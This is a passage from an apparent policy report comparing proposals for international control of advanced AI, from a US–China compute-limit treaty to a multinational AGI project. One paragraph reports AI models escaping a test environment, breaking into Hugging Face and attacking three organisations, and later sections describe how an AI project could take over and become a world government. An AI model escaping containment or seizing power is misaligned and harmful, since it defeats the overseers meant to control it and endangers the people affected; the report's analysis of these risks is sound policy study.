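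Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government that hid 1,000 chips could complete a training run slightly over the legal limit in about twelve days. That would not be very dangerous at first, because people already have more capable models, but it would become more dangerous as training methods improved.

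The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and a small group with a new approach might need only ordinary computers.

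The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on international ownership partly to avoid this kind of surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept the surveillance because they want to leave the chips with their owners. They admit that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that a private company with a superintelligence would be a greater threat to liberty.

### An American and a Chinese signature

An executive council would govern the agency, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto any decision by the agency. The director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it. A training run in the middle band would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A German company wanting to train a medium-sized translation model in Frankfurt would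 need two foreign governments to agree.

Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that it reflects who has the power and that a small council could change the rules quickly. But it gives each of the two members a veto, like the one five countries hold on the UN Security Council. The council must also approve "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. Read literally, the rule that both members must agree would let China block an inspection in China. The United States would then have to rely on satellites, spies and informers, though the draft forbids members to interfere with most such monitoring.

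Like the Congress that Hamilton described, the agency would depend on governments to enforce its decisions. It could order a developer to pause a training run, but each country would set its own penalties and use its own police. This should work against a company that hides a project from its government, but not against officials who run a secret project on their government's orders. Gromyko's plan for national courts had the same weakness. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who try to build a superintelligence, but someone would still have to arrest them.

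The draft is harsher towards countries that stay out. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. If an outsider tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then use other means to disrupt the project. Every member would have to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not obstruct them. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a superintelligence built by any outsider to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a country cannot be free to stay out, a difficulty Einstein never resolved in his plan for a world government. The coalition would claim authority over countries that had never accepted it.

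### If the United States or China broke out

These measures might be enough against a country that imports its chips, but they would be much less effective against either member of the council. Concentrating chips in known places would make them easier to disable, and Scher and colleagues hope that this would deter a violator. The register would therefore also be a list of targets, which Zaidi and Dafoe identified as a reason for states to resist inspection. If one of the two great powers bombed the other's data centres, it would be attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

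There might also be very little warning. At the speed assumed in the table, a centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and reach 10²⁶, a hundred times as many, in about twelve days. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so the warning could be longer, but the consultants of 1946 were counting on a year's warning. Scher and colleagues concede that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against this because they think monitoring is feasible and existing AI is too useful to give up.

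A country that withdrew would lose its right under the agreement to run AI chips, but it would still physically have the chips. To limit the damage from a withdrawal, the council could, under the draft, cap chip production so that nobody built up a large reserve. It would also consider whether a buyer might leave before approving any transfer of chip-making machines.

None of this would make the two great powers equal. According to The Standard, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. If the agreement collapsed before the balance changed, the United States would resume with five times China's computing power. China might worry about this as the Soviet Union worried about American bombs in 1946. The United States, for its part, would have stopped while it was ahead, though in 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated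 the lead at only about six months.

### Chips compared with uranium

In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but only a few companies make advanced chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. An agency could watch this industry with far fewer people than the Atomic Development Authority would have needed to survey the world's mines. Plutonium made in 1945 could still go into a bomb, but chips usually go out of use within a few years, so a limit on production would gradually reduce the stock.

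Taiwan complicates this, since China claims it as its territory and is unlikely to let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects Taiwanese nuclear plants under an agreement that also includes the United States.

The comparison becomes less favourable over time. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, and better design can reduce this only so far. But the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could do it in a week without permission. Progress can also be sudden, as with the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which by itself was worth about two years of such progress. The agency could keep lowering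 its limits, but it would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers.

A ban on research might slow this down, but it would not affect models that people can already copy. An auditor may notice a theft of plutonium because there is less in the store, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Many developers have also published their weights for anyone to download, and the draft does not try to recall these models. Chips keep no physical record of their past calculations that inspectors could examine, as they did the plutonium samples that exposed North Korea's undeclared work.

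An agency founded now would have to inspect training and also check whether people were using finished models to do forbidden research. Scher and colleagues consider the second task much harder, and say it might become impossible. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously able to contribute much to building a superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That is no longer a safe assumption, because the UN panel has found that the complexity of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every few months, as Engadget reports.

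For now, national governments control the supply of chips. The United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, and in 2022 it limited China's ability to buy advanced chips or make its own. By the end of its 2026 financial year, Nvidia had effectively lost access to the Chinese market for data-centre chips, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Governments can therefore restrict chips without an international agency, but these controls serve American policy and give China a strong reason to build a separate industry. In July Huawei exhibited a system that links many of its own chips to train large models. If China succeeds, a future agency will have to watch two supply chains, including one that the Chinese government controls and that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

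### The slower route in AI 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It describes step by step how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen had also commented on the draft by Scher and colleagues.

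In the new scenario, the two governments make a verified agreement to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they spend about a decade learning to make AI safe and spreading its power widely, while keeping the process reversible. The economy still grows extremely fast. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the means as slower research, more transparency from the laboratories, and a wider distribution of power among companies and countries.

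Scher and colleagues would halt progress until researchers had solved the safety problem, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues would let it continue at a slower pace. Governments might find a slowdown easier to accept because they would not have to give up the benefits, but it would be harder to verify. Inspectors can check whether a banned training run has taken place, but to enforce a slower pace they need to know how capable each new model is and how much of the research is already being done by AI. The models would also keep improving, so a government that left the agreement in 2035 would start with much more dangerous models than one that left Scher's halt.

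The plan to spread power more widely partly makes up for this, because a country that broke the agreement would gain less if its rivals had systems nearly as good as its own. The dispersed atomic plants in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan were meant to work the same way.

Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause and reports that people who want faster development have dismissed the fears of superintelligence behind it as exaggerated. Another objection is that showing how the steps would fit together in a scenario doesn't show that either government would take them. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would keep it that way.

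### The European Union's powers over AI companies

The European Commission, a supranational authority, can already give orders to AI companies. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, and restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not need member governments to vote on each case, and it deals directly with the companies, as it does under Euratom.

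Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic soon led the Commission to consider using these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had attacked three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. The Commission sent both companies requests for information and had received their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings, which might begin that month or in January. It had not fined either company.

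The law applies mainly to products on the European market and exempts some research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the European market. The companies may challenge this in court. Even if the Commission wins, it will be acting after an escape. An agency meant to prevent superintelligence would have to inspect the laboratory before the test.

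The Commission's strongest threat is to exclude a company from the European market. Suppose a company has sales of €100 billion, including €20 billion in Europe. The largest fine would be €3 billion, and the company could avoid future fines by leaving Europe and giving up its sales there. It will probably obey a rule if doing so costs less than losing those sales. But if it expects superintelligence to be worth trillions, neither the fine nor the lost sales will stop it from training a model in Texas, where the Commission has no police. The American government might also protect the company, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

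### Whether two great powers are enough

Supporters of an agreement between the United States and China do not think it needs a new sovereign. Scher and colleagues argue that a determined coalition led by these two countries could bring in almost everyone else, or suppress the projects of those who refused. They point to the nuclear arms treaties that Washington and Moscow carried out without trusting each other and without any authority above them. Under START I, signed in 1991, the two sides conducted hundreds of inspections in the first few years, and each had to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

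The history of those treaties also supports the other side. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last agreement limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Each treaty lasted while both governments thought it served them, as the critics of 1945 said any arrangement between sovereign states would. The world survived the end of these treaties because both sides could still retaliate. If an AI agreement failed and someone soon built an uncontrollable superintelligence, there might be no chance to negotiate another.

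Whether both governments would want the agreement to last depends on how great they think the danger is. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade any government to stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leader values a superintelligence that serves his country at 10 and one that goes wrong at minus 100. If he puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, he expects to lose 1 by building it (0.9 × 10 minus 0.1 × 100), so he has no reason to cheat. At 5 per cent he expects to gain 4.5, and only the other side's threats can deter him from cheating.

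This is a problem for a long pause, because the pause is meant to make superintelligence safer. As researchers succeed, breaking the agreement will look more attractive, perhaps well before the risk is low enough for everyone else. Spreading the technology, as in *AI 2040*, would help. With other countries close behind, success might be worth only 4 to the leader, who would then still expect to lose about 1 at a 5 per cent risk. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would have to agree before lifting the limits, so a government that was ready sooner would have to persuade the other or leave the agreement.

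## Proposals for a single international body that would build or hold advanced AI

Scher and colleagues would leave AI chips with their owners and ban the most dangerous work everywhere. Other writers want one international body to do that work and forbid everyone else from doing it. If the body or its members could enforce the ban, this would be a full monopoly of the kind Turlington wanted for atomic energy. No government has adopted such a plan.

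### When a technology might need a world authority

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world government with these powers would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Any of them could stop an arms race. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He warned that a bad one might last forever because, unlike a badly governed country, it would have no rivals to overtake it, no neighbours to set a better example and nowhere for its people to emigrate.

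In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered when the world might need such an authority anyway. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as an atomic bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

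The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary: many act selfishly, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

If anyone could make a bomb at home that could destroy a city, states would need what Bostrom called preventive policing. He thought that more than one person in a million might be willing to use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Among eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000 attackers. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, the other 80 could each destroy a city. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, while AI watched for suspicious behaviour and alerted officers.

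If the danger came from governments, for example because a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, the world would need an authority that could restrain states, and surveillance of citizens would help little. Bostrom suggested that this authority might keep nuclear weapons to discourage cheating, as Russell had proposed in 1945. Some technologies would require both surveillance and such an authority, because one state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everybody else. Advanced AI is mainly a problem between states as long as only huge data centres can produce the most dangerous systems. If people could run such systems at home, governments would also need to police individuals.

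Bostrom argued only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball. He left open whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh their dangers, and admitted that a surveillance system built for emergencies could make tyranny more likely. But he doubted that governments could safely wait for a clear warning, since they may need decades to negotiate and might have only days. His argument also does not require the authority to be legitimate. In theory, one superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else would be enough, the route that Russell called less desirable.

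### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international laboratory that alone could develop the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Everyone outside the laboratory would have to keep their training runs below 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues later chose. Member states would require cloud companies, which rent out chips, to enforce this limit, and would verify one another's compliance. They would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

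MAGIC would control its own computers and models and share the benefits among its members. It would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023, try to make them provably safe, and only then move on to more capable ones. Hausenloy and colleagues did not propose a voting rule, although someone would have to decide when a model was safe enough to move on to the next.

Guards would patrol the site, the computers would have no connection to the internet, and the scientists would work in separate groups. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies got into Los Alamos.

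One proposal would put an international AI laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. If Singapore seized the laboratory, stronger countries could probably force it to give the laboratory back. But Singapore could not defend the site against those countries, so choosing a small host reduces the danger of seizure by the host while increasing the danger of seizure by a stronger country.

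In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) added an emergency system that would let regulators halt training or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would test the system in regular drills. Critics object to exempting MAGIC from the limit on training because a very capable AI could escape from an international laboratory as well as from a company if nobody knows how to control it. The exemption is easier to defend if the main danger is competition, since a laboratory with no rivals could stop without falling behind.

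### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar present Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, as a precedent. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. In 1964 it agreed to own the system jointly with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

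Each member's votes depended on its international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5, so no decision could pass without it. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, which had to include some European votes. For some of these decisions, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

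Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate the terms, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40 per cent. This is good evidence that a leading country may quickly share control of a valuable technology. But the United States risked little by giving up votes, because no country could use telephone satellites to dominate the world. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledged that AGI would have much more military importance, and left open how to enforce an agreement if one member gained a decisive advantage.

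MacAskill set out a design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and China could join later. The project would own its models and hire one or more companies to build them in data centres spread among the founding countries, with half in the United States. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. This limit is a thousand times the MAGIC limit, and 100,000 H100s would take about four months to reach it at the speed assumed earlier.

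Votes would depend on investment. The United States would have 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that obeyed the training limit 10 per cent. Other investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as what principles to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

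This leaves a possible loophole, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds. Only the rule about the founders' consent would then restrain it, and MacAskill left that rule out of the draft treaty in his appendix. The rule would be easy to restore, and he expected many of his details to be wrong.

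MacAskill proposed two protections against an American seizure. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also, if technically feasible, encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six founders would have to agree to decrypt them. He did not propose an international guard force, so host governments would presumably protect the sites.

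### A constitutional convention for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. His *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025) called for a global federal organisation, founded by an assembly of states like the American constitutional convention of 1787. Powerful states would have more say in the assembly than weak ones. The earlier *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* suggested weighting votes by population and economic output. If the two counted equally, China would have about 17 per cent of the votes and the United States about 15, so the Americans would have far less control than in MacAskill's plan.

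The Coalition's appeal on Manifund, a funding website, lists three parts of the new organisation: an agency to set and enforce safety standards, a second agency for secure computing, and a laboratory. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a laboratory in which states and AI companies would pool their resources and share control and profits with member states and their citizens. The laboratory would be partly decentralised, so a host government might be able to seize only some of it, though there would be more sites to guard.

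This plan is the closest of the three to what the federalists of the 1940s wanted, and the Coalition's members include a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which was founded in 1947. The Coalition is very small, with ten member organisations and about $60,000 raised by early 2026. In January 2025 Guerreschi wrote that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, but a year later Guerreschi thought everything depended on Trump and Xi, and the Coalition was now trying to win over a dozen people who might influence Trump. If the two leaders negotiate the main terms first, the assembly will have much less to decide.

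### The host government takes over the data centre

Suppose the project in MacAskill's design completes an AGI, and a week later an American president sends soldiers into the data centres on American soil. The other founders would use their switches. If a switch works by sending a signal, the soldiers could defeat it by cutting the cable first. Chips that run only while they keep receiving permission from the founders would be safer, because they would stop when the cable was cut. But the American government would still hold the chips and could try to remove the controls.

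Encryption would protect the weights in storage, but the project would have to decrypt them inside the chips to use the model, unless someone found a practical way to run such a large model in encrypted form. If the model was running when the soldiers arrived, or if an engineer had already helped the government, the Americans might get a complete copy. Otherwise, they could train a new model with the help of the American companies that had built the first. If the original run had taken four months on all the project's chips, repeating it on half of them would take about eight months.

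A government that seized a running AGI could use it the same day, whereas one that seized a uranium plant under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have needed many months to make bombs, and its rivals could have used that time to seize plants of their own. The other founders would still have half the chips, but divided among eight countries, with about 6 per cent each. The Dutch and Japanese governments could stop exports of chipmaking equipment, which would hurt the United States within a few years but would not affect the chips it already had.

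A government might not need soldiers to take an AI model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If someone copied it, the other members might not find out until the thief used it. By contrast, the foreign staff at a uranium plant would have reported a seizure within hours.

Copying could also help the other founders. If each of them kept a complete model, the United States could not gain sole possession by seizing its own copy. But every copy could be stolen, so the founders would have to choose between better protection from one another and better protection from outsiders. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, nine sites would have almost a 9 per cent chance of losing at least one.

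### An agency stronger than its members

An international agency that built superintelligence might become stronger than all the great powers, whereas the critics of 1945 thought an agency without sovereignty would be too weak to keep the bomb from a great power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. The agency's governing board would probably decide what its AI should do. If the AI then took over AI research and quickly produced a superintelligence, the agency might be able to raise its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. It would then be a singleton and, in practice, a world government, although no state had agreed to give up its sovereignty.

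The Atomic Development Authority could not have grown this way. Even with bombs, it would have needed thousands of police, officials and soldiers to govern, and they could have refused to obey. Advanced AI might do their work. Niebuhr thought that only a tyrant could create a government without a community to support it, and AI could make it much easier for a tyrant to do so.

The project could end up governing the world only if progress were very fast and happened mostly inside it. Forethought considers that possible but does not claim to know how likely it is. If several rivals caught up within months, the project would be a rich and influential agency, and its members could still threaten to withdraw their money, chips or territory. Governments would have to design the project before they knew how powerful it would become. A country might reasonably accept an American majority in a satellite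 company but refuse one in a project that could become a world government.

### Caplan and Thiel on the danger of a world state

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century and also handled other dangers badly, because people were afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A body that ruled by fear would therefore be badly suited to holding an advanced AI, because the first signs of trouble might be small faults that only junior engineers noticed.

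Past totalitarian regimes ended when they lost a war or when a leader died and less committed people took over, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. In an extract on the blog Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that foreign rivals make succession harder to control. A regime must let its future leaders learn about other countries or it will fall behind them, but what they learn weakens their faith in the regime. A world government would not have this problem. He feared that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes might be used to justify one.

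He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admitted that this was guesswork, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The number is too rough to compare with estimates of the danger from AI. His account of how such regimes end is more useful, because advanced AI could solve the problem of succession even in a country that still had rivals. An AI trained to continue a dictator's policies would not die or abandon them, and a dictator with automated police would not need the loyalty of human ones.

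The danger of dictatorship exists even without an international body. Forethought warns that if a private company built AGI first, its chief executive might be able to ignore the board and the shareholders and become a dictator. A government that built it first might become a dictatorship over its own citizens and then over other countries. Caplan's argument is therefore a stronger reason to leave advanced AI unbuilt, or to let several groups build it, than to prefer one company or one country to a coalition.

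Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, makes a religious version of the objection. In February 2024 he discussed political theology and an existential risk he thinks people overlook with the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. In 2025 he told the New York Times that people's "default political solution" to all existential risks is world governance, as quoted in Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. That September he began four private lectures on the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he warned in them against a one-world state.

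In Thiel's account, the Antichrist wins power by constantly talking about Armageddon. The magazine Arc quotes his fear that people desperate to avoid a third world war will not "think too hard about the details of the peace". This worry is reasonable even to someone who doesn't believe in the Antichrist. Einstein, for example, wanted a world government but was vague about what would restrain it. SpaceDaily reports that Thiel also treats tax treaties and financial surveillance as signs of an emerging world government. This is less convincing, since states made those treaties and can leave them.

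Fortune (2026) observed in July that the Antichrist in Thiel's latest essay looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. His stake in avoiding regulation is a good reason to be suspicious of his argument, but it does not refute it. Guerreschi's Coalition lists Thiel among the people who might persuade Trump to support a treaty.

### Ways to limit the project's power

MacAskill's main answer is that a group of governments is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single government. If each of the nine founders had an independent 5 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that at least six would do so, enough to decrypt the model together, would be about one in a million. The true figure would be much higher, because a war or an economic crisis could affect many of them at once. An American government that seized a running model would also not need five other founders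 to help decrypt it.

Bostrom suggested a similar division of control for surveillance, in which several independent parties would have to permit any use of the system. Dividing control this way also makes a system slower to use in an emergency. If six founders must approve every use of the model, four can prevent its use by disagreeing or not answering.

A narrow mandate might also help. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent catastrophes, and MacAskill's draft treaty calls for rules against making the AI loyal to any single country or person. Briggs's objection to limited world government still applies, because someone has to decide where the limits are. Unlike a bomb, the AI could be trained to refuse orders outside the mandate, but whoever controlled the training could later remove the refusal.

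MacAskill would also make the arrangement temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States kept a similar promise in Intelsat, but a project that had become the world's strongest power could ignore the deadline. The founders could help enforce it by making the authorization to run the project's chips expire on the same day, though this would work only if the project had not built its own chips by then.

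The remaining possibility is several projects that inspect one another. An American-led and a Chinese-led project, for example, could exchange inspectors and agree to stay at about the same level. Neither could dominate the world while the other kept up, and people in each could look to the other for ideas or refuge. But this gives up the main attraction of a monopoly, which is that one body can stop without losing a race. Each project would have to believe that the other had really stopped, so governments would again face the verification problems that the single project was supposed to avoid. MAGIC's fallback, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, would not protect against tyranny in the same way, because one organisation would still control them all.

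### Models that anyone can download

In December 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download are some months behind the best closed ones. A monopoly that began now could cover only new models, because nobody can recall existing copies. The project would therefore start with a lead of months. MacAskill wants it to be able to pause for a few months at a dangerous moment, but without an effective ban on outside training, one pause could use up most of that lead.

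As training becomes more efficient, the project would also have to keep lowering its limit on training done elsewhere, as would the agency that Scher and colleagues proposed. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that MAGIC would have to do this, and admitted that limits on computing power might eventually stop working.

Tyranny is less likely if rivals are only a few months behind the leading project, because the leader would find it hard to rule them. But this protection could disappear if AI began to improve itself very quickly. MacAskill considers a case in which efficiency rises 100,000-fold in one year. At the recent rate of threefold a year, that gain would take more than ten years, so a rival six months behind would be about five years behind by today's standards.

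The best downloadable models come from China, which would not be a founder of MacAskill's project and would have no duty under it to stop publishing them. He would offer countries that keep to the training limit cheap access to the project's models and a share of its profits. China might also want a founder's vote, but MacAskill did not include China among the founders because he assumed that the United States would not accept that.
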